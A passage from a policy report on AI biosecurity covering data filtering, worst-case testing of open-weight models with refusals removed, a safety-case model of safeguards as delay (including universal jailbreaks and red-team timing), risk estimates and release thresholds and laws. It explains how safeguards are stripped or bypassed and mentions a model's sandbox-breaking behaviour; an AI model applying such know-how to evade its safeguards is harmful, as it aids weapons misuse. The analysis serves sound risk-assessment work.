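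Filtering also leaves a model able to understand dangerous information that someone gives it, and the filtered models could use such information when, for example, a search tool supplied it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined outside information with further training. Filtering might still hinder a novice, who would have to find the right documents without knowing which ones to trust.

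Filtering out only part of the biology material in a model's training data may do little to reduce what the model knows. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The remaining half may have contained most of the same facts. The two models could also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the data.

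Thoroughly filtering dual-use virology out of the training data makes a model less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. A developer can exempt vetted scientists from a classifier guard, but a filtered model lacks the material for everyone, so the developer would have to offer those scientists a separate model.

Filtering has also had problems with biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that knowledge filtered out of the open model Evo 2 could persist or be recovered, although the model's predictions were still too weak for reliable misuse.

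### Testing the model at its worst

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, set the precedent for testing an open model without its safeguards. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but not build one as good from scratch. They removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it, with access to a web browser, to do better on biology tasks.

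On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, one of the company's closed models, on one test and did worse on the other three. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek. The altered model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

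According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached OpenAI's High level, and the company released the weights. METR (2025), an outside reviewer, assessed the testing method but not whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

The comparison with o3 is only moderately reassuring. OpenAI had judged o3 below High, but a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss it said its earlier models were already close to that level. If gpt-oss at its worst was roughly as capable as o3, there may have been little room for error.

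The test also measured only what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025. Someone with better training methods or search tools can apply them to the same weights years later. The developer of a hosted model can respond by testing it again and adding filters, but OpenAI can't add filters to copies of gpt-oss that people already have. An open model therefore needs a wider margin below the danger level than a hosted one.

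The researchers did not give rival open models the same extra training. They acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at their worst. It probably makes gpt-oss look like a larger addition to the risk than it was. That is a cautious error when deciding whether to release one model, but the study therefore doesn't show how dangerous the open models already in circulation were.

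In 2026, Thinking Machines ran a similar test by training versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. It found that they gave no new uplift on CBRN tasks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company's account doesn't give scores or mention extra training in biology, so it is harder to judge how close the test came to the worst case.

### How Reflection AI assessed Beam

*Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release on 16 October, but the technical report is dated November. Unless an earlier edition came out with the weights, outsiders could not examine the full assessment until people had already downloaded the model.

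Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models and rated its risk as "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons are not among the four categories it rated, although it did test whether Beam refused requests about them. These are the results on the four tests of biological knowledge:

| Test | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
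| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |

Beam ranked first on the pathogen test, which is the test closest to weapons work, but four other models scored within one point of it. The test has 100 questions, so each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. The results therefore support the claim that Beam is about as capable as other leading open models, but they don't show that any of these models is safe.

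Beam averaged 27.9% on a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, which put it eleventh. When Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each task, Beam's score rose to 51.6% and its rank to fifth. The higher score is more relevant to the worst case, although an attacker would need to know which attempt was best.

Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions, towards the lower end of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%. Gray Swan's attack test also covered chemical weapons, but it measured how well Beam's safeguards worked.

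The main weakness of the assessment is that Reflection AI reports no test of Beam with its refusals removed. This probably makes little difference to the knowledge scores, since Beam refused only 4.9% of the advanced biology problems. It matters more for the other evidence behind the company's conclusion about biological weapons, namely Beam's refusal rate and the small planning trial, which refusals may have skewed. An attacker could remove the refusals and might also make Beam better at biology through further training.

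Reflection AI says it removed duplicates, personal information, sexual material and some material about carrying out cyberattacks from its training data, and that future filters will target individual harms. For biology, its report documents neither targeted filtering nor a worst-case test of the model. The report is more recent than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, but it is a less demanding test of the risk.

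### When small additions accumulate

Reflection AI mainly argues that Beam adds little to what anyone can already download. This argument is strong when applied to a single release, because an attacker could already get a better result from another open model on most of the biology tests. Keeping Beam private would have left those models available to attackers and deprived everyone else of Beam.

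The argument is much weaker when applied to a series of releases, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues conceded that gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". Thinking Machines later released Inkling after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Reflection AI has since included both gpt-oss and Inkling among the 12 models it used as a baseline for Beam.

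Small increases in risk could compound across releases. Suppose companies agree to release a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 10% over the best open model available. If eight releases in a row each use the full allowance, the chance becomes about 2.1 times what it was (1.1⁸). Even though every company has followed the rule, after 25 such releases the chance is nearly 11 times as high as it was at the start.

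A stricter rule that allowed no release to add anything would avoid this in principle, but the tests are too imprecise to enforce it. On a 100-question test, a company could reasonably treat a five-point gain as noise, and four such gains in a row would total 20 points.

For risk to accumulate, some of the models have to improve on what is already available. A hundred models that match the best existing one would leave an attacker's best option unchanged, and on most of these tests Beam did not match it. But a model can also add risk by being cheaper or easier to use. Reflection AI says Beam needs three to four times less computation to run than many models of its class. This may not matter much to a well-funded attacker, but it could give more people the same ability. This is one reason Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not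 sufficient".

Comparing each new open model with a fixed standard would show how much the danger has grown over successive releases. OpenAI did this in part when it asked whether gpt-oss could reach OpenAI's High level, though it also compared the model with other open models. Reflection AI defines "Limited" by comparison with similar open models, so a far more dangerous model could receive the same rating if similar models had become just as dangerous.

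A fixed limit also has a drawback, because once one company has released a model above it, restraint by the others does little to reduce the risk. The marginal comparison is therefore reasonable evidence about what one company's decision will change, but governments and the industry also need to know whether the total risk is acceptable.

### How far behind are open models in biology?

How much a closed model's safeguards can achieve depends partly on how far open models lag behind it in biology. SecureBio estimates a lag of about four months for capabilities in general, but the gap in biology could be larger or smaller.

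On virology troubleshooting questions, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% in Reflection AI's comparison, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own tests. These scores are only roughly comparable, because Reflection AI used text-only questions from a newer edition of the test, OpenAI used an older set that includes images, and Astra declined some questions. They can't establish which model is stronger, but they give no sign that closed models are far ahead at this kind of troubleshooting. Closed models may have a larger lead in designing new biological agents, which the tests in Reflection AI's comparison largely leave out.

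### The case for releasing weights

If the best open models already know this much, withholding another one may hinder research more than it prevents misuse. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could examine what the missing data had changed. Open models also help people build defences. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to produce classifiers that check content against a written safety policy.

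Open models benefit scientists who can't get trusted access to a closed one. The CDC researchers who reportedly ran into Claude's restrictions, for example, might have found an open model useful. If only a few companies have strong models, everyone else depends on what those companies decide to refuse.

The argument that releasing a model helps defenders is probably weaker for biology than for software. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often help to fix it the same day, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured. Giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time could therefore favour the attackers, at least at first.

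A developer can get some of these benefits before it publishes the weights. Thinking Machines proposes giving access first to a limited group, then to the public under monitoring, and releasing the weights only after that, if the evidence supports it. Researchers could also train the model further on the developer's computers, where the developer could still watch for misuse and withdraw access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly, and it also recommends a tiered approach based on risk.

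Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. A period of monitored access would show how ordinary users behave and might expose careless attackers, but careful attackers would have good reason to wait until they could download the model.

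## How is all this turned into an estimate of risk?

To turn exam scores, trial results and red-teaming hours into an estimate of risk, someone has to judge how many people would try to build a weapon, how likely they are to succeed, and how much a model and its safeguards change that. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) does this with a formula. Anthropic does it mostly in words, and a researcher at GovAI has tried to estimate the yearly probability of an attack. All three approaches depend on guesses about events that have rarely or never happened.

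### Safeguards as lost time

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that risk stays below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer with a hosted model. Without safeguards, the model would give attackers meaningful help, so the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk below a threshold and can't simply argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

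The paper treats safeguards as a delay. Someone who spends weeks getting past filters has less time for the weapon and may give up before finishing it. The calculation therefore starts with how long an actor would be willing to spend. Some people would stop after a few weeks and a few would carry on for a year. A function f(t) describes how common each length of time t is. The paper counts only serious attempts, in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on the project.

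The next part is p(t), the chance of success within that time. It requires three curves: one for people with no model, one for people with an unguarded model and one for people with the guarded model. Specialists estimate the first curve from what they know about the obstacles and the second from capability tests.

The last part, E(r), is the total time an actor loses to safeguards before getting answers to r requests. To estimate it, the developer has a red team try to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests and records how long they take. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. Constant bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the developer only tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, based on a separate test of how hard it is to open a new one.

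Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the harm per success, times the chance of success averaged over the time actors would spend. With N for the number of attempts and D for the harm, this is

R = N × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is a weighted average, in which each length of time counts according to how many actors would spend it. The uplift is the difference between two such values:

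uplift = R(guarded model) − R(no model)

(The paper's printed formula for the risk without a model uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This must be a slip, because the definitions around it require the curve for people with no model.)

To get the guarded curve, the developer stretches the unguarded one. If an actor makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. The paper assumes that the actor has the same chance of success at both points:

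p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. The chance that an attempt succeeds averages 0.1% without a model, 0.4% with an unguarded model and 0.15% with a guarded one. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10% | 0.10 | none |
| Unguarded model | 0.40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
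| Guarded model | 0.15% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The unguarded model adds about one success every three years, and the guarded model adds one every 20 years. The safeguards therefore remove five-sixths of the uplift. If each success killed 10,000 people, the guarded model would still add 500 expected deaths a year, and the developer would have to compare that with its threshold.

The average doesn't show how the chance varies between actors. It would be 0.15% if all 100 actors had that chance, but also if 90 had no chance and the other ten each had a 1.5% chance. In the second case, safeguards that only discouraged the 90 would not reduce the risk.

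### If one jailbreak is enough

How well the safeguards work in this example depends on whether an actor has to defeat them again for every request. Suppose each actor spends 240 days on the project and makes one request every three days. With the unguarded model, the chance of success rises linearly to 0.4% on the last day. Now suppose getting each request past the safeguards takes another five days. Each request then takes eight days, so the actor gets 30 answers instead of 80 and completes only 90 days' worth of the project. The chance of success is 90/240 of 0.4%, or 0.15%, as shown in the table.

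If the actor instead spends five days finding a universal jailbreak and can then ask anything, 235 days remain for the project. The chance of success is 0.39%, and the model adds 0.29 successes a year instead of 0.05. The safeguards are almost useless in this case, even though getting the first request through is as hard as before.

| Cost of evasion | Days left for the project | Chance of success | Added successes a year |
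|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days for every request | 90 | 0.15% | 0.05 |
| 5 days, once | 235 | 0.39% | 0.29 |
| 60 days, once | 180 | 0.30% | 0.20 |
| 150 days, once | 90 | 0.15% | 0.05 |

A single search for a jailbreak would have to take 150 days to give as much protection as needing five days to jailbreak each request. The UK AI Security Institute's expert took a little over seven hours to find a jailbreak for the better defended of two systems, though a novice would probably take far longer.

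Fast repairs can force the actor to search for new jailbreaks repeatedly instead of just once. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after three days of use, the actor gets three days of work for every five days of searching, and the model again adds 0.05 successes a year. If blocking takes 30 days, the model adds about 0.24 successes a year. The imaginary developer in the paper updates its filters every 24 hours, which would be fast enough in this example, but it can only block jailbreaks it has discovered.

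The formula also fails if the safeguards are very strong. If each request took 12 days of evasion, the guarded chance would be 0.08%, lower than the chance without a model, so the formula would give a negative uplift. Anyone facing that delay would stop using the model, so the true uplift can't fall below zero.

### The claims that carry the most weight

The safety case for this imaginary developer rests on three main claims. The first is that the model could add a dangerous amount of risk only by helping novices along one particular route. The second is that safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold. The third is that the safeguards stay in place. To support the second claim, the developer has to show that its tests overstate the risk if they are wrong, and that it can correct a problem within a month.

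Perhaps the weakest part is the assumption that the test requests represent what an attacker would ask. The paper's only evidence for this is expert assessment. If there are many routes to a weapon, an attacker can choose one that the test leaves out. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work, since a user who can't get those answered probably can't get the others answered either. But this works only for requests that the experts and the filters recognise as dangerous. The scientists Anthropic banned got a lot of help by presenting their projects as ordinary research, and most of them didn't need a jailbreak. For people like them, E(r) would be close to zero whatever the red team found. This safety case leaves out experts like them, but novices can also ask questions that look harmless.

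The red team must also be at least as able as real attackers. In the paper, the developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues and makes sure that none of them owns shares in the company. The team can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. Such a team would almost certainly beat a typical novice. However, thousands of people may attack a popular model for fun, and if one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, every novice can use it. Under the paper's proposal, the red team therefore keeps working after release and also looks for other people's jailbreaks. Anthropic's automated attacker recently matched or beat the best human entries in the company's bounties, which suggests that even a good human team may overestimate the time an attacker needs.

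The paper describes the one-month deadline for repairs as arbitrary, but a simulation suggests that it is short enough. In the simulation, the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment, and people with projects already under way continue at the speed the unguarded model allows. With the paper's example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a weapons project takes a long time even with full help, so a one-month deadline left some margin. But the simulation assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, and news of a working jailbreak might attract more. The deadline also does not protect against an attacker who needs only a few days of help, which the paper leaves as an open question.

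Developers may not be able to meet the deadline either. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. If a repair is late, the developer in the paper restricts access to the model. That would drive away customers, so the claim depends on the company's willingness to restrict access as well as on its engineers' ability to finish repairs on time.

The claim that safeguards stay in place looks easier to support, and the paper gives it little attention. The paper supports it with the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic's biology filters were off for its contractors for eleven months because of an internal setting, with no outsider involved.

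### Anthropic's verdict in words

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed eight ways someone might get lasting help with a known chemical or biological weapon and considered how likely each one was, rather than using a formula of this kind. It published seven of the eight.

| How someone might get lasting help | Anthropic's main reason for thinking it unlikely |
|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | It knew of none that had recently been public |
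| Find a new one | Extensive red-teaming had turned up only a limited number, mostly with degraded answers |
| Buy one | The seller would have to avoid everyone who might report it for the bounty |
| Exploit a vetted user's exemption from the filters | It vets and monitors those users |
| Steal the model's weights | Its security should stop most attackers |
| Use a copy that someone else stole | The thief would have to distribute it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down |
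| Ask about subjects that seem harmless | It designed its filters to limit this |

Anthropic considered the first of these the most likely. Some of the others involve many people. One life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the filters, and a few hundred users elsewhere were also exempt. Anthropic was also willing to provide a version without the filters to US government users with security clearances, which millions of people hold. It expected to grant more exemptions over time. Its confidence about theft does not extend to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

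From this list, Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible". This conclusion covered both the risk its own models added and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic did not explain how it combined the eight possibilities, which matters because an attacker needs only one of them. For instance, if each of the eight independently had a 2% chance of working for a given attacker, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one worked.

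Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons higher, as low "but with substantial uncertainty", even though it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to give much help with them. The rating depends on the model's limited ability rather than on safeguards, because Anthropic had not extended its filters to cover all the relevant uses. The evidence was mixed. The model scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology on which people with doctorates scored 0.14. But when experts used a model in a trial to plan the reconstruction of a virus, their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that 1.8 would be enough to rule out the danger. There is no formula for converting these results into a rating, and other specialists could reasonably have chosen a different one.

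In August, after discovering the gap in its contractors' filters, Anthropic raised its February rating for known weapons from very low to low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the new report, two of the four risk categories moved up, neither beyond low. The contractor platforms were not among the seven published routes, and such omissions are the main weakness of arguing from a list. thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's separate list of ways a misaligned model could cause harm. He argues that handling eight named dangers is poor evidence that the company could handle an unexpected one, because it prepared specifically for those eight.

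A formula wouldn't have revealed the missing route either, but it can show how much such a route might matter. In the invented example, moving from the guarded to the unguarded model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.25 percentage points. If one of the 100 attackers had found work as a contractor, the expected number of successes would rise by 0.0025 a year, which is 5% of the guarded model's uplift. Twenty would have to find such work to double that uplift. On those numbers, the known gap made little difference unless attackers had learned about it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks other undiscovered gaps are more likely, which is a stronger reason for the higher rating.

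The size of the revision is hard to judge because Anthropic attached no probability to "very low" in February. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the August report has a formal model of the risk from misaligned AI but is "less formalized" on weapons. Outsiders can also disagree about whether the evidence supports a verbal rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for a different danger, the automation of research. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the weapons rating, which rests on other evidence.

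### From a test result to a yearly probability

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to put numbers on the quantities that Clymer and colleagues leave to specialists. He considers one kind of attack, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. He divides potential attackers into three groups by education and makes six estimates:

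- the number of people in each group
- the share who could make a suitable virus in a laboratory
- the share whom the authorities or other defences would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He then asks how a particular set of test results would change these estimates. In his main scenario, a panel of experts judges that AI can produce satisfactory plans for an attack, and a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti estimates that this group contains about 20 million people, 1% of whom could make such a virus without AI, so the share rises to 11%. Across all three groups, the number of capable people increases from about 89,000 to 981,000.

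Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| | Before the advance in AI | After it, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
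| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

In Righetti's estimates, the number of capable people grows 11-fold but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, because he thinks the newly capable people are much less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with laboratory doctorates. He also assumes that AI doubles the rate at which people without such doctorates try. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed, so their formula would leave out the increase in risk from this doubling.

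These figures describe a hypothetical model that no one has tested. The eight-week laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no gain on its core sequence of tasks, which were simpler than making influenza. The estimates also leave out states, larger groups and weapons such as anthrax that don't cause epidemics. Righetti estimates that expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year if AI also helped people identify new viruses with epidemic potential.

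The central figure of 14,000 may understate the expected harm. It appears to be the median of his simulations, and the range extends much further above it than below. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for a product of several uncertain numbers, the mean would be about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. A company that bases its decision on expected harm should use the mean, which depends mostly on the worst and least certain outcomes.

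### How much can anyone know about the inputs?

The main objection to all of these calculations is that the events are too rare to test the estimates. If the true chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker were 0.15% a year, the probability of seeing none in 20 years would be 97%. At 1% a year, it would still be 82%. Twenty years without such an epidemic would therefore give us very little evidence about which estimate is closer, even though one is almost seven times the other.

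Experts have disagreed about similar questions and have sometimes been wrong. Righetti notes that two scholars used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. In a survey published in 2005, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. More recently, virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the eight-week laboratory trial. That is a reason to doubt Righetti's method, which relies on similar judgements about who could make a virus.

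Better data may be hard to get. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that variable biological data and the role of tacit knowledge make it difficult to quantify uplift and establish credible baselines. Without a credible baseline, p(t) for people with no model is uncertain, and so is everything calculated from it.

The worked example assumes 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success without AI, which gives one success every ten years. Righetti's central estimate implies about one every 670 years. If the example started from his estimate and kept the same ratios between the three success rates, the guarded model would add 0.00075 successes a year instead of 0.05, a result 67 times smaller for the same model and safeguards.

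Righetti replies that companies and governments have to make these decisions anyway. A verdict such as "very low" also depends on assumptions about how many people would try and how likely they are to succeed, but those assumptions are left unstated. When they are given as numbers, two people who disagree may find that they agree about the laboratory work and differ only about how many people want to cause an epidemic. The research he reviews recommends simple models, a range of expert opinion and a written discussion alongside the numbers. Clymer and colleagues also think an uncertain model is generally better than none, though they call theirs a "toy model" and advise caution when the result depends heavily on the model's details.

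A developer can choose a pessimistic value for each input to be safe, but because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling four of them makes the estimate 16 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that tests this conservative would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

The reply is most convincing when two situations are being compared, because some of the unknowns cancel out. Righetti uses the same chance of an epidemic and the same number of deaths with and without the advance in AI, so errors in those estimates don't affect the ratio. He finds a roughly sevenfold increase and his reviewers a sixfold one, even though the range around each of his probabilities spans a factor of 70 or more. The reviewers had read his analysis, though, which may have drawn their answers towards his. In the worked example, too, the safeguards remove five-sixths of the uplift whether there are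 100 attempts a year or one.

In a safety case, the developer has to show that the risk is below a fixed threshold, not just that one option is safer than another. Any error in the number of attempts or the harm per success, two of the least certain inputs, then carries through in full to the risk estimate. A developer can therefore be more confident using such a model to choose the better of two filters than to claim that either is good enough.

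## What must a developer show before release, and who checks?

Nobody can yet estimate the yearly risk from a model with much confidence, so release rules depend mostly on what the model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed its thresholds. Laws in the European Union and California require large developers to have a written safety policy, and EU law also requires adversarial tests. Government specialists attack some models before release, but they have no power to block a release.

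### Five thresholds at three companies

| Threshold | Whose uplift | Ability | What it triggers | Recent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Significant help with a known type of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections | Claude Opus 5.5 treated as past it |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Replacing the rare experts a novel weapon requires | Protections of at least that strength across more uses, and advice to policymakers | Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 below it |
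| OpenAI High | Novices with some relevant background | Meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-Rosalind-6 past it |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous new threat, or the whole process without people | Safeguards during development too | No released model past it in biology |
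| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before general release, and tighter security | Gemini 3 Pro below it in November 2025 |

Anthropic's definitions come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, and OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). CB-1 and High are similar, since both concern existing weapons and people with modest training. But none of the three companies specifies how many people a model would have to help. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that High could mean enabling anywhere from 0.01% of novices to all of them. Among the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's analysis, that range runs from 2,000 people to 20 million.

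Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, lowering the threshold in one respect and raising it in another. The earlier version covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" COVID-19, whereas damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. But the earlier version required only that a model could significantly help a team with expert support, wording that Anthropic's safety roadmap still used in October. Under the new version, the model has to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the agent to deploying it, on a team that already has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes.

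Anthropic (2026) says it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern", and the new text is more specific. But the timing is awkward because, the following month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Under the earlier wording, Anthropic might have reached a different verdict on the model's ability.

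The new wording still leaves a lot to judgement. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, teams used it on research problems, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold but asks what result would have put it above. Without an answer, outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will decide that a model has crossed it.

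### Precaution and proof

Both Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their lower thresholds as a precaution in 2025. Google also took a precautionary approach that August, when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level that the company sets below its threshold. OpenAI's wording has since become firmer. In July 2025 it said it would "treat" ChatGPT agent as High, but in its November 2026 safety document for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it said that both versions "meet" the High threshold. Scores on the tests for that level had fallen slightly since the previous model, so a jump in ability doesn't explain the change.

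Anthropic now also applies some precautions meant for CB-2 to a model it places below that threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model is below CB-2 but has the expanded biological safeguards first used on Claude Fable 5. These are close to what the policy would require above the threshold. The exact verdict therefore matters less, because a mistake would leave fewer uses unprotected.

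Safeguards against weapons-relevant help also make models less useful to biologists. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that filters on Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research tasks and pass them to the older Claude Opus 5. Organisations that want fuller answers can apply to a verification programme for the life sciences. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, but that is the company's own assessment.

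OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how much a score can depend on which version of a model the company tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Rosalind refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Astra's refusals had therefore probably hidden about 15 points of ability.

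Rosalind scores 85% when refusals are counted as correct answers, compared with Astra's 90%. Astra's figure was therefore probably an overestimate, as a deliberately cautious figure should be. Testing a version that refuses almost nothing would give a more exact score.

### What the companies have promised

Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

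GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy used to commit it to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

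Anthropic's remaining promises don't cover weapons very well. The company still commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. But it defines "highly capable" by whether a model can automate AI research. A model could cross CB-2 without meeting that definition, and then none of the commitments to delay would apply. The same definition determines when Anthropic must have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for a review at any time, but both of these measures are discretionary.

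### What the law requires

GovAI notes that company policies like these were a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Perhaps as a result, the American laws mostly require a company to publish a policy and follow it.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also demand that the developer withdraw a model from the market.

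A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. It requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk, including CBRN weapons, and to have safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking. They must normally bring in independent evaluators and give the EU's AI Office a report on each new model. The Code is the closest thing to a legal requirement for the tests that UK AISI and FAR.AI carry out, but it doesn't set a pass mark, such as a number of hours or a success rate.

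EU law defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a jailbreak alone does not count as one. But a signatory must update its report if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and a universal jailbreak for biology could well be such a reason.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law doesn't prescribe any test of safeguards. Developers must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. A smaller company can be exempt from the main duties even if its model is just as capable,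 and this exemption matters most when the company releases the model's weights.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form". This makes the companies' usual defence, that the information is already public, part of the law, but people could still dispute whether a tailored explanation of published facts is substantially similar to the originals.

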